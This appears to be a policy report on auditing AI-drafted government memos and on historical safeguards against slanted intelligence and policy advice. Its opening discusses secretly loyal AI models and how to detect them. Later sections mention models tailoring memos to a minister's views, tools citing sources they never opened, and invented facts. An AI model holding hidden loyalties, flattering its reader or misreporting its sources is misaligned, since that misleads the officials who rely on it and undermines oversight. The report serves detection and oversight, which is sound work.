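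Nobody has found a deliberate secret loyalty in a model that people use. The closest example in this research agenda, which sets out to establish the threat, is Grok 4's tendency to consult Musk's views, which xAI called unintended. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because the audits that governments can perform would often miss one. Still, planted loyalties are probably rare, because few people have the access to plant one, and a company that wanted to tilt its model could instead edit the system prompt in minutes and blame an employee if anyone noticed. For now, officials probably have more to fear from changed instructions and accidental effects of training.

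*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that the risk will become serious within a few years, but argues that secret loyalties should be easier to catch than harmful aims that nobody intended. There are few likely beneficiaries, and the post counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, so testers can check for favouritism toward each by name. One person is also unlikely to have compromised several companies, so a government could give the same task to Claude, Gemini and GPT and investigate any differences. This defence would weaken if one company pulled far ahead, which the post says is more likely than not.

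Trump's staff could have made this comparison in a few minutes by asking two of Grok's competitors his question about Venezuela. If all three had given the same answer, Musk's interests probably wouldn't have been the reason for it. All three could still have left out the same thing, just as models from four companies all gave pensions a far smaller share of social spending than Spain or Germany does.

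## Ways to audit an AI-written memo

Any department can check the memos its AI model drafts, even though few can inspect the model's weights. There are five checks, and each catches different faults. Suppose an AI system wrote the shorter of the two memos on the hospital buses, which didn't mention the four bad districts or the lack of comparison districts.

### Tracing each claim to a source

A checker marks every factual claim in the memo and compares it with the passage that supports it. The bus memo's two claims are that missed appointments fell by a fifth and that a national service would cost £40 million a year. Both match the sources, so the memo passes. It would have failed if the model had written that the buses "cut" missed appointments, because nobody knows what caused the fall.

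This check would have caught the invented West Ham match in Birmingham, but it would not have caught an omission. As *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out, an omission leaves nothing in the text to verify.

Tracing a claim takes a few minutes if the memo gives page numbers and much longer if it doesn't. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Karl Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and investigations, recommends linking key statements to their sources with timestamps or short references. The checker still has to open the source, since some AI research tools cite documents they never opened.

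### Looking for the facts that should be there

The checker has to start from the source to find an omission. Someone who hasn't seen the memo reads the evaluation and lists the facts that could change the decision. For the buses, these might be the fall from 10 to 8 per cent, the rise in four districts, the lack of comparison districts, the cost, and the trial's length of only six months. The memo contains the fall and the cost but not the other three.

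Comparing the list with the memo takes a minute or two. Making the list takes much longer, because someone has to read the source documents, which is the work the AI system was meant to replace. The check also misses any fact that the reader overlooks, and it doesn't measure how prominently the memo presents each fact. The Iraq estimate would have passed because it included the agencies' admission of how little they knew, even though that admission was on page 13.

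Karkehabadi and colleagues have partly automated the comparison. They had a language model calculate how probable a summary was, given the source text before it. Then they changed one fact in the source, such as "nearly three quarters" of primary schools to "nearly two thirds", and repeated the calculation. The summary's probability should fall if the summary contains the original fact, and change little if it doesn't. In the bus evaluation, a tester could change "four districts" to "two", and the memo's probability should hardly change.

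The method was tested on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained a particular fact and the other omitted or blurred it. Given a randomly chosen summary of each kind, the method identified the one with the omission 76 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on which of four models did the calculation. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the best rival method scored 64 per cent.

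Those scores were averaged over up to three changes to each fact. With a single change, the method scored 71 to 78 per cent. This fell to 59 to 62 per cent when Karkehabadi and colleagues corrected for the effect of rewording the source without changing its meaning, so the method was partly responding to wording. It also did better on numbers than on qualifications and the reasons for decisions, which matter more here because AI summaries often drop caveats.

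The method is too unreliable to clear a memo, but it could help a department choose which of several thousand memos a person should read first. It needs at most four calculations per fact, but it also needs the model's probabilities, which officials usually can't see when they use a model through a chat window. A person still has to choose which facts to test.

### Changing the reader

A tester can rerun the original request with one detail changed. For the bus memo, the tester could name a minister who has praised the buses, then one who wants savings, then no minister at all. Another test is to replace "make the case for extending the buses" with "set out the case for and against". If the four districts appear only in the version for the minister who wants savings, the model is fitting the memo to its reader, as several models did in published tests.

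Paired runs will not catch the missing districts if every version of the memo omits them. They also do not replace auditors' deeper searches for hidden aims.

Drafts also vary by chance, so the tester needs many for each minister, perhaps thirty. A second model could count how many mention the districts. The computing costs little, but the tester needs the original prompt.

The German government's guidelines and a guide from Cambridge's Bennett School advise officials to try several prompts for any question, and AlgorithmWatch supports this advice. It could backfire if an official tries five prompts and submits the draft they like best, so a reviewer should be able to see all five.

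### Asking for a second draft

Another person or model can answer the minister's question from the original documents. The second drafter should not see the first memo, because people who write with a slanted assistant tend to adopt its view. A finance analyst who opened the bus evaluation would probably find the table of districts, and might also suggest running the buses for another year alongside comparison districts. The other checks could easily miss that option, because the evaluation may not mention it.

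A second model can draft the same memo in a minute but may repeat the first model's omissions. A person may need a day or more, so a department could commission human second drafts for only a few important memos. When the two drafts differ, someone must also work out which is right.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) suggests that models can also check people, by testing their interpretations for bias. It also recommends that governments remain able to make policy without a model. Writing an occasional second draft without one would give officials practice. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no figure for how often a second draft catches an omission.

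### Keeping the prompts, sources and edits

Saved prompts and drafts can show how the slant got into the memo. The official may have asked for "the case for extending the buses in three sentences". Or the model's first draft may have mentioned the four districts, and a senior official may have cut them. The finished memo would be the same either way, but the department would need to change its prompts in the first case and speak to the senior official in the second.

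Records help an audit only if someone reads them. Storing them is cheap, but searching them and removing confidential material takes staff time. The records also won't include a hint that a minister gave in a corridor or a chat on an official's own phone.

Hopkins is particularly concerned about unrecorded corrections. If a careful reviewer restores the four districts, the file shows no error and the department never learns that its tool drops such facts. He wants staff to log these corrections as near misses, and departments to count how often staff restore context, rewrite conclusions or reject a draft. Without those counts, a department can't tell whether a low error rate comes from a reliable tool or from staff who are good at fixing its drafts.

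### What officials have to keep

The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, published in August 2026, explains which AI material federal agencies must keep. A prompt or an answer probably becomes a federal record if staff save it in an agency system and use it for official business, but using an AI tool doesn't in itself create one. Preliminary drafts that nobody circulates generally don't count as records.

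Even a draft that counts as a record may not last. The National Archives lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one that staff used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. If American officials had circulated the first draft of the bus memo, they could probably have deleted it once they had the final version, and the evidence that someone had cut the four districts might have been lost.

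Each agency decides which of its AI material counts as a record, and Wilkinson calls the result a gray area open to many interpretations. The National Archives gives one example of an employee who abandons her AI research and another of a security team that uses a log of AI use to investigate a colleague. Neither covers the ordinary case of an AI draft that becomes the agency's advice. Under a simpler rule in King County, Washington, prompts and results are public records if they relate to county business.

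In *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, the National Archives of Australia says agencies should keep AI output that contributes significantly to an important document or provides evidence for a decision. Agencies may destroy most prompts, but may need to keep those behind important documents. If an agency can't keep a prompt it needs as evidence, the archives tells it to consider whether to use AI for that task at all.

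Australia's finance department requires staff to disclose AI content that significantly influences decisions, but not routine drafting or summarising that a colleague reviews and approves, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. An official could easily regard the bus memo as routine summarising, even though the missing districts might have changed the minister's decision.

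The New Zealand government gives the example of an adviser who drafts advice with AI and then edits it. The adviser's agency may need to keep the final text, the AI draft if it contributed meaningfully, the prompt if readers would need it to understand how the text was written, and evidence that staff reviewed and approved the text. For the bus memo, these four records would probably show who removed the districts.

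### When outsiders ask for the prompts

British information law covers AI prompts and answers that officials produce for work, according to *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* by the ICO, which regulates this law. The ICO tells public bodies to search an AI tool's saved chats if a request covers them. But the law gives access only to information that a public body holds. When someone asked the Home Office about its use of ChatGPT, it replied that it held no information, and the ICO agreed in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025).

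In March 2025, a requester asked DSIT for the AI prompts of four of its ministers and the answers they received. DSIT held the records but refused to release them because separating out the confidential parts would be a "grossly oppressive burden" (DSIT, *Response*, 2025). Its explanation referred to the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who was not one of the four. The department seems to have reused its wording from another refusal. If officials filed the prompts with each memo, a requester could ask for those behind a single decision, and the department would find it harder to refuse because of the burden.

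American agencies have withheld records of AI use by citing a privilege that protects internal discussion before a decision. The housing department withheld over 100 documents about DOGE staff's use of AI there to find regulations to change or abolish. Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that the department claimed the privilege for prompts and "deliberative AI input". The city of Colorado Springs gave a similar reason for withholding its mayor's AI chats, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). By September 2026, no court had published a ruling on whether such chats are open to the public.

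Other requests have succeeded. Texas's transportation department released many of its employees' conversations with ChatGPT. Records from Washington State showed that half of the Bellingham mayor's letter seeking state funds for a Native American tribe came word for word from ChatGPT.

Some secrecy may be reasonable, because officials who expect to see every half-formed question in a newspaper may stop asking useful ones. But they can still keep their prompts without publishing them. An internal auditor or a court may be able to read records that the public can't, as the judge did in the humanities case.

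### Human oversight without instructions

Many governments require people to oversee AI output but seldom explain how. AlgorithmWatch found this in British, German and European Union documents. British officials, for example, must "review and validate AI outputs", which assumes that a reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. The German government requires human oversight but lets each authority decide where it can use AI and still trace how it reached a result. The US Department of the Interior (2026) requires "human oversight" to validate accuracy and recommends critical review and carefully worded prompts to address bias.

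A senior official could check both figures, approve the bus memo, and truthfully claim to have followed such rules. Before clearance, a more useful rule would require someone who hasn't read the draft to list the five facts in the evaluation most likely to change the decision, then mark where each appears in the memo. An auditor could later check whether anyone had done this.

AlgorithmWatch adds that reviewers who see one memo at a time can't notice when a chatbot gives many officials the same slanted answer. Someone has to compare memos across the department.

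### How many memos to review

If 2 per cent of a department's memos are slanted and reviewers check 50 at random, they have a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one slanted memo. The chance that none of the 50 is slanted is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36 per cent.

Auditors may read a slanted memo without recognising the slant. If 2 per cent of memos are slanted and auditors spot the slant half the time, each memo they review has only a 1 per cent chance of leading to a catch. If they review 50 memos, their chance of catching at least one slanted memo is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, they would have to review about 300.

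Finding no slanted memos in a sample of 50 is weak evidence that an AI system rarely writes them. Even if almost 6 per cent of the system's memos were slanted, reviewers who never missed one would have a 1 in 20 chance of finding none in the sample.

Random checks would not remove much slant. If 2% of memos were slanted, a department that produces 1,000 a year would have 20 slanted ones. A random sample of 50 would contain one of them on average, and reviewers would miss it half the time. It makes more sense to check every memo on a large or irreversible decision, and to use the random sample to estimate how common the problem is elsewhere. If the department has kept its prompts, reviewers who find a slanted memo can also look for others written with the same instructions.

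### What an AI drafter makes possible

AI drafters have advantages for an auditor. Pulvino and colleagues got more test memos from ChatGPT than any civil service could ask its staff to write. A department could run the bus request a thousand times before adopting a model and repeat the test after every update. If it found that the model dropped unfavourable districts, it could change the standing instructions for everyone at once and test whether the change had worked.

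A model can also quickly and cheaply write a second memo that argues against its first. A human drafter might need another day to write the case for ending the buses, and might not try very hard. The opposing memo will probably be most useful during clearance, when officials still have time to check the points it raises. A minister with only a few minutes may not read a second paper.

These checks help only if departments carry them out, and the usage figures that governments publish now don't show whether they do. Departments could publish the results of paired runs for each new model, including the failures, and the number of memos they changed because of an opposing draft. They could also test their reviewers by removing important facts from old memos and reporting how many of the gaps the reviewers found. This would give a measured detection rate to replace the assumed 50 per cent.

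## Which safeguards have worked

Most checks on AI-written memos are too new to have a track record. But governments have tried for decades to stop human drafters from slanting advice, and researchers have tested some of these methods on working analysts.

### The cases compared

| Case | Slant | Origin | Safeguards in place | What exposed it | Before or after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
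| Iraq, 2002 | Caveats weakened or lost | Shared belief, haste, wish to persuade | Dissent notes, joint approval of the text | Failed search for weapons, then inquiries | After |
| Robodebt, 2015 | Legal objection removed | Officials seeking savings | Legal advice, consultation between departments | Court cases, royal commission | After |
| Central Command, 2014–15 | Bad news softened, according to many analysts | Editing by senior intelligence staff | Written standards, other agencies' reports | Analysts' complaints | During the campaign |
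| Venezuela, 2025 | Rewrite requested, main judgement kept | Aide to the intelligence director | Written standards, analysts' resistance | Leaks, disclosure request | After |
| Humanities grants, 2025 | Leading question, one-line verdicts | An official's prompt and the model's answers | Review by the agency's acting chair | Lawsuit | After |
| Birmingham, 2025 | One-sided evidence, invented match | Police officers and Copilot | Senior approval, advisory group, national review | Leaked report | After |
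| Chinese ship, 2026 | False claim about cargo | Chatbot, unchecked by the analyst | Unknown | Officials re-examined the report | Before boarding |

In every case but the ship, someone at the time knew the missing fact or had well-founded doubts. The Energy Department's experts doubted the claim about the tubes, lawyers at Social Services doubted averaging, and the Dutch police knew who had ended up in the canal. The safeguards failed because this knowledge didn't reach the people who decided, or because those people had already made up their minds. Better ways of getting existing knowledge to them would have helped more than further research.

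AI drafting weakens this pattern. When an official deletes a legal objection, at least one person knows it is gone and may later complain, leak or testify. If Redbox lost the table of bad districts while converting the bus evaluation to text, there might be nobody in the department who knew to object.

### Successes leave fewer traces

These cases are a poor guide to how often safeguards fail. Suppose officials write 100 slanted memos and their colleagues quietly correct 90 of them. If journalists and judges later expose three of the other ten, the public will know of three failures and none of the 90 successes.

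In a few recorded decisions, a caveat or an independent judgement seems to have mattered. In 2007 Israel asked President Bush to bomb a secret site in Syria. The CIA had high confidence that the site was a nuclear reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had not found the other facilities that a programme would need. In his memoir, Bush says he told Israel's prime minister that he couldn't justify an attack unless his agencies called the site part of a weapons programme. Israel carried out the bombing itself that September. Bush had acted on the caveat, though people still disagree about whether he was right to hold back.

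Later that year the American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Bush wrote that this estimate tied his hands on military action. But the estimate could also be called misleading. The agencies reported the halt in the opening sentence and explained only in a footnote that "nuclear weapons program" excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which continued. They had tightened their rules after Iraq but still put this important qualification where a hurried reader would miss it.

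Canada offers the best comparison with the Iraq failure. In a 2020 article, Alan Barnes, formerly of the Canadian government's assessment office, reviewed the office's papers from 2002 and 2003. He found that its analysts had correctly doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although they had much of the same allied intelligence. They had also faced less political pressure. Canada stayed out of the war, but its prime minister's stated reason was the lack of United Nations approval, so the papers may have made little difference.

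None of these examples proves that a safeguard prevented a bad decision, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Experiments can at least compare people who used a safeguard with people who didn't.

### Written standards

In 1961 American officers gave the planned Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba about a 30 per cent chance of success. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The writer meant "not too good", but Kennedy read the phrase as favourable.

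Intelligence Community Directive 203 is meant to prevent such misunderstandings. Congress required such standards in a 2004 law, after the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate, and the directive first appeared in 2007. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), assigns a range to each term for probability, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and acknowledge important contrary information.

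Another rule requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. The Robodebt proposal would have failed this test, since a month earlier ministers had signed a brief that gave the opposite answer on legislation. But only a checker who had the earlier brief would have noticed the contradiction.

Agencies must have their products graded against the directive. Two raters should agree on a grade and a third should check it, according to *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019). The grades mean little if raters interpret the standards differently. To test whether they do, researchers had 15 people each grade the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems after a training session. All 15 had postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays.

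| Number of raters | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| One | 0.37 |
| Average of three | 0.61 |
| Average of 15 | 0.90 |

A single rater's grade was unreliable, while the average of three was just reliable enough by the usual conventions. Dropping the standard on charts and other visual material raised the reliability figure for three raters to 0.76, because raters could hardly agree on that standard. Some raters complained of "box-ticking", since a report could earn marks for the right headings even if the reasoning under them was weak.

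Working evaluators might agree more often, or real problems might be harder to grade. The raters also had every relevant fact, which someone who grades only a finished memo does not. The trial did not test the rule on explaining changes, the standard that would have mattered most for Robodebt, because there were no earlier reports to compare.

Agreement is only the first requirement. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that the directive also assumes that its standards capture good reasoning and that good reasoning makes judgements more accurate. Nobody has shown that these assumptions hold for the directive as a whole. However, according to the National Intelligence University (2024), the directive's supporters and many of its critics agree that it "raises the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling".

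The record since 2007 fits this modest assessment. Central Command's analysts were already working under the directive when they accused their leaders of softening reports. In 2025, the Venezuela memo explained the FBI's dissent and listed what would change its conclusions, as the directive asks. This made the memo more useful to outsiders but did not protect its writers' jobs.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

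The directive also requires analysts to use techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias". The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

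For the hospital buses, the explanations might be that the buses reduced missed appointments, that something else did, or that missed appointments fell by chance. The rise in four districts would count against the first explanation. Filling in the grid could therefore make a drafter consider a fact that the first draft left out.

Heuer saw no need to test the technique. When people suggested it, he asked whether we can't "have confidence in making a common sense judgment" that it helps. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), who quote him in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, answer that most good ideas fail when someone tests them, and that the technique leaves analysts to decide for themselves what it means for evidence to "fit".

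*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses with untrained colleagues from the same cohort. Each analyst estimated the probabilities of several explanations from numerical evidence, so the researchers could check the estimates against correct answers. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate.

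*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how 50 analysts had reasoned in a test of this kind. Those trained in the technique skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. The two papers seem to rest on the same experiment, so they should count as one test. A separate experiment with 227 people, which used evidence from sources of varying reliability, also found no benefit.

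Simple arithmetic worked much better. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts. These steps cut the average error by 61 per cent and required no training or change in how the analysts worked.

These tests measured how accurate probabilities were, but a decision memo also needs complete evidence and a fair list of options. Structured techniques may help more with those. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) cites a RAND analysis in which intelligence reports that used these techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than reports that didn't. However, analysts chose when to use the techniques, so the difference may have come from the analysts or their topics.

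### Scoring forecasts

An agency can also check whether its judgements come true. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25.

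*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". Two outside experts later determined what had happened. The average score was 0.074, and 94 per cent of the forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 per cent.

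The analysts had been too cautious. Events they gave a 75 per cent chance, for example, tended to happen more often than that. Mandel and Barnes found that making each forecast more extreme, such as by changing 75 per cent to 90, reduced the average gap between forecasts and outcomes from about 13 percentage points to under 5. They chose the adjustment using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help a little less with new ones.

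The analysts also chose what to forecast, and that choice matters. In *Judging political judgment*, their reply to Mandel and Barnes, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warned of "apple-orange comparisons" with forecasters who had faced different questions. Mandel and Barnes also left out roughly a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the wording was too vague to tell whether they had come true. Counting these as partly right or unknown raised the score only to 0.090.

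Friedman (2025) later found the opposite bias, overconfidence, in a different setting. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* draws on 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges in North America and Europe. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that they rated 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering "50 per cent" to everything.

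Friedman also randomly assigned 689 officials to spend about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence before they answered, while 643 others answered without reading it. The officials who read the warning scored 0.274 and the others 0.291 (lower is better). The improvement was real but small, and the warned officials still scored worse than if they had answered fifty-fifty every time.

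The two findings are compatible because the Canadian analysts wrote about their own subjects and managers and colleagues reviewed their work, while Friedman's officials gave quick answers to a survey. A general warning against overconfidence would have helped most of Friedman's officials but made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse. An agency therefore has to measure its bias before correcting it, but *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations don't measure how accurate their forecasts are.

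Vague wording is a common excuse for not scoring forecasts, but MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, developed a way to score forecasts expressed in words. It tried the method on ten published products, including the main judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates, and found that the certainty they expressed matched the outcomes reasonably well. The Canadian office's forecasts were easier to score because its analysts recorded numerical probabilities in internal drafts and removed them from the finished reports.

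Scoring forecasts does not reveal omissions. A bus memo could forecast costs accurately and still leave out the four bad districts. Most decision memos contain no forecast to score, but a department could require one. For example, a memo might give a 60 per cent chance that missed appointments will fall by one percentage point in the first year of a national bus service. Having to state that number would make it harder for a drafter to hide how weak the evidence is.

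### Devil's advocates

Israel has assigned people to challenge intelligence assessments for longer than almost any other country. In 1973 its military intelligence dismissed signs that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. A commission of inquiry then recommended a unit to challenge the prevailing view, and the army named it Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "the opposite is likely".

In September 2023, the head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. According to the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent papers to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an intelligence conference on the 26th, and made his case before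 the head of military intelligence on the 27th. Hamas attacked on 7 October.

This account comes from a letter he wrote after the attack, and he does not claim to have predicted its date or scale. But he identified the mistaken assumption, and his warnings reached the right people in time. As far as Hanauer and Connell could establish, no senior commander asked for an analysis that questioned the assumption until the early hours of 7 October.

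By then the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. A larger staff might have produced a more detailed case, but Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of resources would have convinced commanders. Analysts and border sentries had also reported signs of an attack, and their superiors dismissed those too. Readers may also assume that a unit that must always disagree does so only because that is its job.

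In experiments, assigned critics have helped groups less than people who sincerely disagree. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led to more and better ideas than any of the three versions of role-playing it tested. In another experiment, with 201 employees and managers, groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups with an assigned critic.

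A devil's advocate may still help. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. In most of these experiments, the participants were students or managers working on business problems, and they had less reason than a general to defend an old assumption.

Real disagreement is especially useful when people hold different facts. Researchers gave each member of 135 three-person groups different information about four job candidates, then asked the groups to choose one. Groups that disagreed at the start found the best candidate more often, even if no member had initially preferred that person. The disagreement made members share facts they might not otherwise have mentioned. The same could happen if a finance official and a health official discussed the buses after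 each had read different parts of the evaluation.

### Dissent notes and separate offices

A department can make sincere disagreement more likely by giving another office the staff and authority to reach its own view. The State Department's small intelligence bureau is the usual example. It rejected the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and in 2022 it was reportedly more confident than other agencies that Ukrainians would fight hard against a Russian invasion. But despite its independence, it shared other agencies' mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. People also remember a lone dissenter's successes more readily than the majority's.

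A dissent note helps only if someone reads it. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary of the Iraq estimate before they voted on the war. So even when a dissent appeared in the summary, most senators did not read the full argument for it.

Separate offices can also overlook the same thing. Israel's foreign and domestic intelligence services could have challenged the army's view of Hamas, but Hanauer and Connell found that neither produced much analysis of the threat from Gaza. In the Robodebt case, Social Services did identify the fault, but Human Services controlled the text. If Social Services had been able to attach its own paragraph that Human Services could not edit, the Cabinet committee would probably have seen the problem.

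No experiment has tested dissent notes with officials. The case for these notes rests on a few well-documented episodes and on the finding that sincere disagreement improves discussion.

### Britain after the Butler review

Lord Butler recommended in 2004 that the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee be someone senior enough to resist ministers, and probably in their last job before retirement. He also wanted defence intelligence specialists to have a clear way to register dissent, which Brian Jones had lacked in practice. The government accepted his recommendations. It created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to set standards and training across the agencies, and the Secret Intelligence Service strengthened its checks on sources. British analysts now use a "probability yardstick", which resembles the American list of terms.

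The government did change how it presented its evidence. After a chemical attack in Syria in August 2013, it published a short letter from the committee's chairman instead of a dossier. He judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible, but admitted that the committee did not fully understand that government's motive. Prime Minister David Cameron told parliament that there was no complete certainty. MPs then voted narrowly against military action. The letter's main judgement has held up well, so in this case the safeguard conveyed caveats to readers but did not expose a false claim.

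The reforms did less to improve how ministers used intelligence. Britain intervened in Libya in 2011, seven years after Butler's report. In 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the intervention was based on "erroneous assumptions and an incomplete understanding of the evidence".

### Ranking the safeguards

The ranking below reflects how strong the evidence is that each safeguard improves judgements or decisions.

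| Safeguard | Evidence | With an AI drafter |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring, adjusting and averaging forecasts | Large gains in tests on real analysts' judgements | Carries over, if tested on new events |
| Sincere dissent | Better than assigned dissent in several experiments | Needs people who have read the sources |
| Dissent notes and separate offices | Individual cases for and against | Carry over, if the offices don't share a model |
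| Written standards | Small groups can grade consistently, effect on accuracy unknown | Need changing, because models easily copy the form |
| Assigned devil's advocates | Some benefit in experiments, ignored in Israel | Cheaper, but still not sincere |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | No gain in accuracy in the tests | Little reason to expect more |

A department worried about slanted memos should prioritize dissent over scoring, because scoring cannot detect a missing fact. It should also let the dissenting office write its own paragraph and send it directly to the minister.

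Forecast scoring suits AI drafters particularly well because a model can give probabilities for thousands of questions, and the department can adjust them once it knows the model's bias. The department should score forecasts of events that have not happened yet, because the model may have learned the outcomes of past events in training. It must also measure the bias again after each model update.

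Written standards need the most rethinking. When analysts write "medium confidence", the phrase is supposed to reflect how they weighed the sources. A language model can add it to every paragraph without weighing the sources, as in AlgorithmWatch's example, where a model reported medium confidence in two opposite verdicts. Graders should therefore ask for the evidence behind a confidence level and give no credit for the phrase itself.

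Safeguards that rely on the drafter's own caution are much weaker when the drafter is an AI model. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the Canadian analysts they studied avoided overstatement partly because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers. A model has no reputation to protect and won't have to answer to a minister if the policy fails. An official who signs the model's draft has those reasons to be cautious, but can't tell what the draft left out without reading enough of the source material.
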